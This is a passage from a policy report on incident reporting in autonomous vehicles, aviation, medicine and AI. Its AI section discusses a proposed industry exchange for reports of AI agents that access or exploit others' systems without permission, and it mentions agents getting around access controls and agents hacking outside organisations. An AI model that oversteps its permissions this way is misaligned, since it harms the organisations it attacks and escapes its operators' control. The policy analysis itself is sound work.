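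NHTSA's proposed programme would have offered participants a new route to exemptions. PolicyRisk's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) identifies two kinds: the special exemption, and an exemption from the federal ban on disabling a vehicle's required safety equipment. Participants would have reported to NHTSA regularly and after particular events, and NHTSA would have published some of this information. An independent assessor would have reviewed each participant's safety management and its safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. Varnum's *NHTSA Proposes National Voluntary Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Oversight* (2025) describes two levels of the programme, depending on whether the system needed a human ready to step in.

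NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026. It had wanted the programme to cover a large share of automated driving, but industry comments persuaded it that few companies would join. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, as warning that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit for most potential applicants. Another industry group complained of new operating restrictions. Commenters also raised concerns about the independent assessors and disagreed over how the programme should fit with state rules.

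The National Safety Council wanted NHTSA to make the programme mandatory. It objected to unproven technology on public roads, which a voluntary programme could not have prevented. The council's objection and the industry's both follow from the weakness of the offer, because an exemption was worth nothing to an operator of conventional cars.

NHTSA then made AV STEP even less attractive by improving the alternatives. When it withdrew AV STEP, it cited the wider special exemptions and faster general exemptions as other ways to remove barriers. These gave companies that did need relief even less reason to accept an outside assessor to get it. They cannot explain the original complaints, because the comment period closed in March 2025, five weeks before the framework appeared.

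### If the brake pedal goes

On the day it withdrew AV STEP, NHTSA proposed changing the brake standard, which currently requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. Under the proposal, a vehicle with no manual driving controls would need neither if an onboard system controlled the braking, but it would still have to stop within the same distance. Popa (2026), in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, called the pedal requirement one of the largest remaining regulatory barriers to such vehicles.

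This change alone would not free Zoox from needing an exemption, because the brake standard is only one of eight that its vehicle does not fully meet. Three of the eight were the subject of published proposals by the end of July 2026:

| Standard from which Zoox has a partial exemption | NHTSA's plans by July 31, 2026 |
|---|---|
| 103, windscreen defrosting | Change proposed in March 2026 |
| 104, windscreen wiping | Change proposed in March 2026 |
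| 135, brakes | Change proposed in June 2026 |
| 111, rear visibility | Change planned |
| 108, lamps | No change among the published proposals |
| 201, interior impact | No change among the published proposals |
| 205, glazing | No change among the published proposals |
| 208, occupant crash protection | No change among the published proposals |

Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) describes the plan for rear visibility, and NHTSA said it had several more changes under way. If NHTSA eventually amends all the standards that block cars without controls, companies will be able to certify those cars like any others. They will then need no exemption, so NHTSA will no longer be able to attach conditions to one.

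Tesla may be the first company to benefit. By July 2026 it had begun producing the Cybercab, which has no human controls, but had not explained how it would get regulatory approval. If the rules change before Tesla applies for an exemption, it may never have to accept terms like Zoox's. NHTSA was also auditing Tesla for late crash reports.

NHTSA could still get data in other ways. It can require reports from any company under the statute behind the crash order, and it can investigate defects and seek recalls. But the agency has to do more of the work when it uses these powers. In a defect case, NHTSA has to find the problem and show that it is a defect, whereas an applicant for an exemption has to persuade NHTSA that its vehicle is safe enough.

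There is still a good case for the change. A passenger in a driverless car could press a brake pedal by accident, and a rule that makes the car less safe is not worth keeping for bargaining power. It would be more sensible to regulate the driving itself, and NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving in March 2026. Morrison said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that he wanted to finish the requirements, with tests of specific driving skills, before the end of Trump's term.

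If NHTSA drops the equipment rules before it introduces a driving test, companies will for a time be able to deploy cars without controls and need neither an exemption nor a test. Even a driving test might not replace the data lost with the exemptions, since a vehicle could pass it before sale and its maker owe no regular reports afterwards. NHTSA could model its rules on an international regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026 with American support, which includes monitoring after deployment.

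### California's permits

California regulates the driving directly, so its permits apply to Waymo's conventional cars as well as to vehicles like Zoox's. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues them in three stages. The first allows a company to test with a safety driver in the car, the second to test without one, and the third, deployment, to offer the vehicles for public use. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission.

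Each permit comes with reporting duties. A company that is testing must report within ten days any collision that causes injury or property damage. It must also file an annual report of the miles it drove and its disengagements, such as takeovers by the safety driver. The California Public Utilities Commission requires operators of driverless passenger services to send it all the reports that the DMV requires, according to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

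Miles per disengagement is a weak measure of safety, although journalists and investors used it to rank companies. The figure comes from disengagement reports, which resemble near-miss data and include mileage. The federal crash order lacks both near-miss data and mileage.

The number of disengagements a company reports depends partly on where it tests. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets will record fewer than one that tests in central San Francisco, even if its software is worse. Companies also have to judge which takeovers count, because the rule covers only those needed for safe operation. A company can replay a takeover in simulation, conclude that the car would have driven safely without it, and leave it out of its report.

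The measure can also make testing more dangerous. A safety driver should take over early and often, but doing so makes the company's figures worse. If managers care about the ranking, drivers have a reason to wait longer before they intervene. A driver who fails to intervene produces no disengagement, as may have happened in some of Avride's crashes.

Disengagement reports are most limited when a car has no safety driver. Nobody in the car can take over, so the most common type of disengagement disappears just as the public loses its main protection. In April 2025, the DMV proposed replacing the disengagement report with reports on miles driven and more specific events, such as system failures, vehicles stuck in the road and hard braking. These events can all occur without a human in the car, and a company has less room to argue about whether a car was stuck than about whether a takeover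 was necessary.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, held all the permits it needed to run a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. The California Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion of the service on August 10, 2023, in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). The crash that led to the service's suspension happened less than eight weeks later.

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour, before it stopped again.

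The first collision was another driver's fault, and perhaps no car could have avoided the second. The dragging was different, because the software chose to move. It was also the part that Cruise left out when it described the crash to its regulators the next day:

| Regulator | What Cruise told it on October 3 | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary and a written report, neither of which mentioned the dragging | October 3 |
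| California DMV | A video that ended at the first stop, with no mention of further movement | October 13 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | By telephone, that the car stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance | October 19 |

Cruise tried to show NHTSA the whole video in a meeting on the morning of October 3. Technical problems kept the part showing the dragging from playing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise sent NHTSA a copy that day, before it filed its report under the crash order. The form asked for a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's account ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Its follow-up report on October 11 had the same omission. Cruise did not describe the dragging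 in a report under the order until November 3, a month after the crash.

NHTSA had the evidence on the first day, but in a video file rather than in the report that was supposed to explain what had happened. The DMV did not have the evidence in either form. It learned from another government agency that the car had moved again, and then had to ask Cruise for the rest of the video. The commission's staff requested video on October 5, learned from the DMV on October 11 that a longer version existed, and waited another eight days for it.

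Cruise did not give an honest account of the crash, despite the reporting duties attached to its permits. Regulators put together an accurate one because several agencies were looking at the same crash and talked to each other. If Cruise had answered only to the DMV, its shortened version might have gone uncorrected for much longer.

### The suspension and the fines

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) suspended Cruise's deployment permit on October 24, with immediate effect. The DMV had found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. California's rules list these as separate grounds, so a company that misleads the DMV can lose its permit even if its cars are safe.

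In a second order, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permit to test without a driver. Cruise's authority from the commission to carry passengers without a driver then lapsed automatically, but Cruise could still test with safety drivers. To resume driverless operation, Cruise had to show the DMV that it had corrected the problems. The DMV set no time limit.

On the same day, Cruise claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively" shared the full video with its regulators. An analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission (2023) called this inaccurate in a sworn declaration, because the commission had received the full video only after requesting it.

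The financial penalties came much later. Cruise first offered the commission $75,000. In January 2024 a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full story. Cruise agreed to that sum, and Claims Journal (2024) reported the settlement in June as the maximum penalty. The commission's earlier ruling had raised the possibility of using another law, which allowed penalties of up to $100,000 per offence, or up to $1.5 million for 15 daily offences.

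NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise on September 26, 2024, under its *Consent Order*. In November, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if the company met their conditions. With a third penalty of $112,500, the total came to $2,112,500.

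The suspension took effect 22 days after the crash, while the first fine took eight months and the last took 13. Fines alone would have left the cars on the road during that time, but the suspension removed the danger before the dispute about blame was settled. It also required Cruise to prove that it could operate safely, whereas for each penalty an agency had to establish what Cruise had done wrong.

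The suspension probably also hurt Cruise far more than paying $2.1 million would have, since a company of its size could have paid that and carried on. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide and, a month after the crash, recalled all 950 of its vehicles to update their software, according to Newsday. By January 2024 its leaders had left and it had cut about a quarter of its staff (Fortune, 2024). The suspension cannot account for all of this, because the crash and the allegations of a cover-up would have hurt Cruise in any case.

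Unlike the suspension, the federal settlement with NHTSA required Cruise to report every 90 days on the number of vehicles it ran and the miles they drove in each zip code, its software updates, its known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. Before the settlement, in a review of its older crash reports, Cruise had found four that needed more detail about what the automated system had done.

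NHTSA got these terms only because Cruise had broken the rules, and too late to learn much from them. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, less than three months after the order. A regulator that wants mileage and safety measures would do better to ask for them when it grants a permit, while the company is still operating a fleet.

It is harder to tell whether the threat of suspension makes companies more honest. Cruise knew that the DMV could suspend its permits and still left out the dragging. A valuable permit gives a company more to lose both from being caught hiding something and from telling the truth. The threat encourages candour only if the company expects the regulator to find out anyway and to treat concealment more harshly than the crash.

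### Waymo's freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a second incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents near the construction site involved no collisions or injuries. The DMV nevertheless found an "imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

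The federal crash order would not have required a report of the construction incident, because the cars hit nothing. California's permits let the DMV act when the cars pose a danger, without waiting for a first collision, which in a construction zone could kill a road worker.

By July 2026, Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The incidents began again after freeway trips resumed, and the DMV referred to "recurring incursions" despite corrective measures. A recall requires a company to apply a remedy, but the company can put its cars back on the road before anyone knows whether the remedy works. By contrast, the DMV's restriction requires Waymo to fix the problem before its cars can return to California's freeways, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

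The DMV also acted more narrowly than it had against Cruise. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that the DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, but only on freeways, so Waymo could continue to operate on city streets. A regulator that can withdraw part of a permission can act sooner than one that can only close a company down and may therefore hesitate until somebody gets hurt. The company can also keep most of its business while it works on the fault.

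The restriction also had effects outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company paused freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV had no authority in those cities, but Waymo uses similar software everywhere and would have found it hard to explain why a hazard in California was acceptable in Texas.

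A freeway ban could also increase injuries overall, because some of Waymo's passengers will instead travel by freeway in cars with human drivers, who may crash more often than Waymo's cars. To weigh this risk against the risk of allowing Waymo on freeways, the DMV would need to know how many freeway miles Waymo's cars drive, how often they pass a construction zone and how often they enter one by mistake. Waymo's overall crash rate doesn't include this information. Waymo wants its freeway permission back, so it has good reason to supply the figures if they are favorable.

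## Aviation: protection from penalties in return for reports

Cruise had valuable permits to lose, but its reports still omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. US aviation has used a gentler approach for fifty years. A pilot who promptly reports an honest mistake can avoid a penalty for it. In exchange for the report, the regulator gives up some of its power to punish instead of granting a permit.

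The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, set up the programme in 1975. An investigation of a 1974 airline crash had shown that people in aviation were not sharing safety information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. It has received over 1.5 million reports, or roughly 30,000 a year, according to Boldmethod, a publisher of pilot training material.

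### How the reporting system works

Anyone can report to ASRS, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers. They can describe something that went wrong, such as a near collision, or a hazard that has not yet caused trouble.

The reports go to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The FAA decided that people would report more freely if it never handled the raw reports. Wei and Heim call ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary systems run by a non-regulator, and say NASA's role helped build trust.

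The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure. Each form has a strip that identifies the reporter, so that NASA can contact them with questions. NASA then time-stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA promptly sends the FAA a version without names.

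The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to penalise anyone. It may still learn of the mistake in another way, for example if a controller sees a pilot stray into restricted airspace. In that case, the FAA can record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
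- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she became aware of it or should have.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof of having filed a report. NASA keeps no copy, so only the pilot can show that the report was filed, and the pilot needs to do so only if the FAA brings a case.

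These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. NASA leaves the names in these reports and sends those about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and those about accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The exchange therefore covers mistakes and near misses that did no serious harm, whereas NHTSA's order for automated cars covers crashes but not near misses. The FAA gives up fairly little because it forgives only inadvertent mistakes by people with clean recent records.

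### Programmes with joint review

Once NASA has returned the identification strip, nobody can ask the reporter follow-up questions or offer them more training. Airlines can do both through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which a committee with members from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA reviews each report and tries to agree on a response. The FAA generally does not punish people for mistakes in reports that the committee accepts, but this protection again excludes deliberate violations and crimes.

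Air traffic controllers have a similar programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which replaces the ASRS waiver for those it covers. Its committee brings together the controllers' union, FAA management and the FAA's safety oversight office. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

A joint committee knows the airline or control tower and can fix a local problem directly, but reporters have to trust their employer. NASA offers them more anonymity and can spot a hazard that affects several airlines. Controllers have the most reason for caution, because the FAA is both their employer and their regulator.

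### Why the number of reports is not a rate

ASRS collects no exposure data, and one event can produce several reports. Gilbert (2007) explains in *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* that only the person named on the identification strip gets protection, so a captain and first officer who make the same mistake must each file a report to be protected. A conscientious crew may therefore file two reports about a mistake that a careless crew would not report at all. Airlines can also send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems, so the same event may appear in more than one database.

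The protection also affects what people report. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the waiver, so ASRS probably overrepresents mistakes that could lead to a penalty and underrepresents hazards that involve no violation. If the FAA enforced its rules more strictly, reports could increase even if flying had become no more dangerous.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that crossed the approach to runway 33. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) told Congress that a helicopter over the east bank at the recommended maximum of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a plane landing on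 that runway.

Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, described several sets of records that had shown the danger:

| Record | What it counted near the airport | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports, February 2020 to October 2024 | Close calls between planes and helicopters | 1.5 |
| Collision-avoidance alerts, April 2023 to March 2025 | Cockpit instructions to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | 15 |
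| Radar data, January 2018 to February 2025 | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of a plane | 5.6 |
| The same radar data | Helicopters on two routes within 1,000 feet of a plane | 65.6 |
| Automated risk detection, October 2021 to December 2024 | Planes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

KBIA (2025) reported a narrower count from early in the investigation. Between October 2021 and December 2024, planes and helicopters came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times. By coincidence, pilots also filed 85 ASAP reports in the period shown in the table, but nobody has matched the two sets.

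Pilots filed about 18 of those reports a year. The automated system found about 4,700 encounters a year by its broad definition and about 26 by its narrow one. The number of pilots' reports was therefore equal to 0.4% of the encounters under the broad definition, or about 70% under the narrow one. Neither percentage is the actual share of encounters that pilots reported, because the periods differ and some reports may describe encounters outside the narrow definition. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) found that there was no standard definition of a close encounter.

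The automated data, unlike the pilots' reports, can yield a rate of close encounters. KBIA gives 15,214 close encounters and 944,179 commercial operations (takeoffs and landings) in the same period. That is one close encounter for every 62 operations, and one very close encounter for about every 11,000.

### Why nobody acted

Homendy said in March 2025 that the FAA could have used these data "any time", according to FlightGlobal. The FAA had the radar records but did not use them to track close encounters, and nobody actively monitored the collision-avoidance alerts. The automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 for FAA staff to review. The reviewers looked mainly at whether someone had broken a rule and did not normally check for voluntary reports. They classified none of the events as a near midair collision.

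A compliance review was likely to miss the problem because much of the danger came from accepted practice. Controllers routinely let helicopter pilots take responsibility for avoiding planes they said they could see. This had worked for years, and controllers under pressure to handle heavy traffic had come to depend on it.

The helicopter operators, who could have changed how they flew, knew little about the close calls. A helicopter without collision-avoidance equipment can set off an alert in an airliner without the helicopter's pilot finding out. The Army did not take part in the FAA's data-sharing programme, and Price found no near misses in the Army's reporting system. Price also found that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limits at least once. The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters, so it did not know that this was routine.

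The controllers knew about the danger but could not get the route changed. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The FAA did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The FAA also refused to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, because it used that term for hazards on the ground. It could not show that it had done the annual chart reviews its own rules required.

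Controllers had filed 520 ATSAP reports about the airport between January 2011 and August 2023, and they told investigators they felt comfortable using the system. But protection for admitting mistakes did not reassure some FAA staff, who feared retaliation for raising safety issues, such as a dangerous route, with their managers. One specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired.

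NASA's independence could not solve this problem, because the FAA still had to decide how to respond to the warnings. The FAA had approved the route, employed the controllers and reviewed the evidence, so acting on the warnings meant admitting that its own arrangements were unsafe. The NTSB's finding of probable cause for the accident included the FAA's failures to review the available data and to act on recommendations.

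Some changes did follow when the information reached someone willing to act on it. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had set off alerts in airliners. On March 14, 2025, three days after the NTSB warned that the route was too close to the runway approach, the FAA removed that part of Route 4 from its charts. The FAA then examined helicopter routes at other airports using radar data, cockpit alerts and reports of near collisions, identified hazards and proposed remedies. The NTSB also asked the FAA to define a close encounter, publish a database of them and promptly tell the operators involved.

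### Whether the exchange would work for AI

A pilot who reports a hazard may be aboard the next plane that encounters it. An AI company's staff are rarely in comparable danger from their own product, and most of the harm may fall on customers or strangers. The company therefore has less to gain from what other companies learn.

Anonymity would also be harder to provide, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots in the United States but only a handful of frontier AI developers. NASA (2021) removes the names of companies as well as people, but a detailed account of an agent breaking out of a test could still identify the developer. Removing the identifying details would make the report much less useful.

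The FAA can offer a pilot relief from a fine or a suspended licence. AI developers in the United States generally have no licence to lose, and may worry more about lawsuits and lost customers. Some have proposed legal safe harbours for developers, which would help with lawsuits but not with lost customers.

The conditions of the ASRS waiver would also need to change. A clean record over five years is a reasonable test for one pilot, but a company whose agents carry out millions of tasks might soon fail it. The waiver also requires that a violation be inadvertent. If an agent finds and uses a way around an access control, the act looks deliberate, even though nobody at the company intended it. A rule for AI would have to specify whose intention counts.

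A closer equivalent would protect individual engineers who report to an outside body. There are many of them, they often see problems first, and like pilots they have careers to protect. An engineer at a large company could remain anonymous even if readers guessed the company. However, the FAA controls the penalty a pilot fears most, while an engineer may fear being dismissed by their employer. The protection would therefore have to bind the employer.

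The Reagan National data also suggest that voluntary reports are not enough. Radar and automated detection showed how often aircraft came close, whether or not anyone reported it. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is their activity logs, which developers and the companies using the agents usually hold. The FAA neglected data it already had, but an AI regulator might first have to get access to the logs.

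### The SAFE proposal

In the summer of 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies, proposed an AI reporting system modelled on ASRS. The alliance launched on July 27 and had more than 120 member organisations by August 4, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its members include Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, but Cawley (2026) reported in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that it started without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

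The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members would report when an AI system accessed or exploited someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the probing was unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, a company that believed its agent was only attacking a simulation would still have to report the incident.

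According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to:

- notify affected organisations as soon as possible;
- send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate;
- provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. Members would also keep records of the agent's prompts, tool use and permissions, which an Nvidia executive compared to an aircraft's flight recorder. These records would give investigators much more information than an ASRS report, which is one person's account.

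SAFE would give those who report very little protection. Axios found no formal safe harbour in the draft. TinyFish (2026) points out that reports would go to the alliance, not to an independent body like NASA, and that removing identities was only a design principle at that stage. SAFE would leave existing legal duties in place, and a private alliance cannot stop a regulator from fining a member or a customer from suing it. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", which might make members more cautious about what they disclose. Members might also have to publish an account of the incident, which ASRS never requires of a pilot.

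No law requires companies to join SAFE, and no regulator offers them relief in return for reports. The alliance is counting on cybersecurity firms' habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But the threats that firms share information about are usually attacks by outsiders, whereas a SAFE report could describe an attack by the company's own agent, and a victim's lawyers would want that report as evidence.

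In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Leading AI developers have a separate group, the Frontier Model Forum, which shares information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It has no role in mandatory incident reporting, according to a presentation published by NIST, the US standards agency.

Even without OpenAI and Anthropic, SAFE could learn about some of their incidents from the victims. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was among the organisations OpenAI's agents hacked, helped write the draft. Cloud providers and security firms may also notice an attack before the developer admits it. These outside organisations could tell SAFE what an agent did on their systems, but they would not have the developer's logs. If an agent broke its limits without leaving the developer's network, they would probably see nothing.

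## Medical products: earlier access in return for later data

A pilot has to file a report before the FAA will waive a penalty. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, often gives the benefit first. It lets a company sell a product on incomplete evidence and asks for the rest later, when the company already has the permission it wanted.

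### Accelerated approval of drugs

For ordinary approval, a company has to show that its drug benefits patients, such as by helping them live longer. Showing this can take many years. Since 1992, the FDA has also been able to grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate, an indirect measure such as whether tumours shrink. According to *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, the surrogate must be "reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit", and the company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug has that benefit. If it doesn't, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

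The company gains mainly because it can apply before it finishes the longer trial. The FDA's review gets only slightly faster. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* puts the median time saved on priority applications at half a month. Patients can also gain a great deal. Pembrolizumab, now a standard treatment for melanoma and some lung cancers, was approved through this route.

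But a surrogate can mislead. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* examined 23 withdrawn cancer indications (approved uses of a drug), each supported by a single-arm trial, which has no comparison group. One was withdrawn even though 66% of patients in its trial had responded to the drug.

### How many trials finish, and how late

*Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes* reports that 60% of the accelerated approvals granted between 1992 and 2025 were confirmed, 26% still have trials under way and 14% were withdrawn. Confirmation can be weak evidence of clinical benefit, because some confirmatory trials measure another surrogate. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that a quarter of the cancer drugs it studied showed low clinical benefit when they moved to full approval.

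Many trials also run late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 had unfinished trials, and 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. The delays averaged about 20 months, according to Medical Economics, and the four longest ranged from more than five years to nearly 12.

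The watchdog's figure of about a third understates the problem, since many of the unfinished trials were not yet due. A study reported by HCPLive looked only at the 100 required trials that companies had finished or should have finished by September 2021, and found that 54 were late. Companies had completed 27 of the late trials, typically a year after the deadline, and another 24 were still outstanding.

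More recent figures cover only cancer. In August 2025, 18 of the 67 drugs awaiting confirmation (27%) were overdue. By then, 31 cancer indications had lost their accelerated approval. The 23 approved on the basis of single-arm trials had kept it for five years on average, and one for ten.

Patients take these drugs and insurers pay for them in the meantime. Medicare and Medicaid, the two main public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials between 2018 and 2021, according to AJMC (2025). Some of that money will have bought effective treatment, but nobody could say how much.

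### Why a company might take its time

Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year and its maker thinks the confirmatory trial has a 30% chance of failing. Delaying the trial by a year costs the maker little if the drug would pass, because it is on sale anyway, and brings in another $200 million if it would fail. On average, the delay is worth about 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million.

The FDA could offset that gain by threatening to withdraw approval for lateness alone. If keeping the approval is worth $1 billion to the company, a 6% chance of losing it in that year would be enough. But if the company privately thinks the trial has a 90% chance of failing, delay is worth $180 million, while the approval might be worth only $300 million because the company expects to lose it soon. The chance of withdrawal would then have to be 60%, so the threat works least well for the drugs most likely to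 be ineffective.

These numbers are invented. The delays also have innocent causes. According to BioPharma Dive, the inspector general's review attributed delays to changes in the standard of care and in drug ownership. Approval itself can also slow a trial, even when the company wants to finish it, because patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a study that might give them something else.

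### Why approvals are hard to withdraw

The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval after a failed trial, but doing so can take years. The confirmatory trial of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023. The maker had contested the withdrawal, and doctors kept prescribing the drug during the dispute.

A late trial puts the FDA in a harder position because the agency has no new evidence against the drug. Sarepta's Exondys received accelerated approval in 2016 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Eight years later, its trial had not shown whether the drug worked, according to MedPath's *Inspector General Questions FDA's Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs*. Withdrawing the drug because the trial was late would punish the company, but it would also take a treatment away from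 families who may believe it is helping and have few alternatives.

Companies sometimes withdraw disputed drugs themselves. Biogen withdrew its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in January 2024 after poor sales and inquiries by Congress. Because the decision was Biogen's, a drug that sold well might have stayed on the market.

The HHS Office of Inspector General later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* and had concerns about three drugs, Aduhelm, Makena and Exondys. The office recommended that the FDA define when its internal council on accelerated approval must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed, and the recommendation was closed in May 2026 without action.

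### What the 2022 reform changed

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting a drug accelerated approval. The FDA said in 2025 guidance that when it sets this requirement, it does not intend to grant approval until the company has met it. In some cases, the agency may require that all the trial's patients already be enrolled, according to Clinical Leader (2026). Companies must also report on the trial's progress every six months. The law also streamlined the withdrawal of approval when a company does not pursue its trial diligently, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026).

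Starting trials before approval looks like the most useful of these changes. The company does the hardest part of what it promised while it still needs something from the FDA, and it can recruit patients before they can get the drug outside the trial. *Factors in Time to Full Approval* found that trials begun before approval finished sooner. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because companies start early when they are more confident in the drug.

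It is too soon to tell how much the reform has helped. Among confirmed drugs, the average time to full approval fell from 57 months in 1992–2014 to 38 months in 2015–2025, but most of the second period came before the reform. If the periods refer to the date of accelerated approval, these figures also overstate the fall, because a drug given accelerated approval in 2022 can count as confirmed by 2025 only if its trial was quick.

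Confirmatory trials are worth pressing for because they can expose harm as well as a lack of benefit. IntuitionLabs reports that one drug lost its approvals for sarcoma and follicular lymphoma in June 2026 after a safety signal appeared in its confirmatory trial.

### Device reports that the public could not see

The FDA once relaxed the reporting requirements for some medical device makers. Makers normally file a separate report on each serious injury or malfunction. These reports go into MAUDE, a public database that doctors and researchers search for signs of dangerous products. Starting in 1997, the FDA let some makers send it quarterly summaries of certain events instead, and these summaries did not go into MAUDE. Makers still had to report deaths individually. The FDA granted 108 of these exemptions, according to MedTech Dive.

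The summaries were for "well-understood" problems, so that FDA staff could concentrate on new ones, an agency spokesman told KFF Health News. NHTSA's reasoning was similar when it dropped some minor crashes from its reporting requirements.

In November 2018, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) revealed that breast implant makers had used the summaries to keep thousands of apparent injuries out of public view. Later disclosures raised the number above 350,000, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. In March 2019, KFF Health News, then called Kaiser Health News, reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden database since 2016. According to its *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*, even a recent head of the FDA had not known the programme existed.

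The FDA announced in May that it would end the programme. In June it revoked the remaining exemptions and published the old reports (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event*). There were more than six million reports, including 2.1 million about dental implants.

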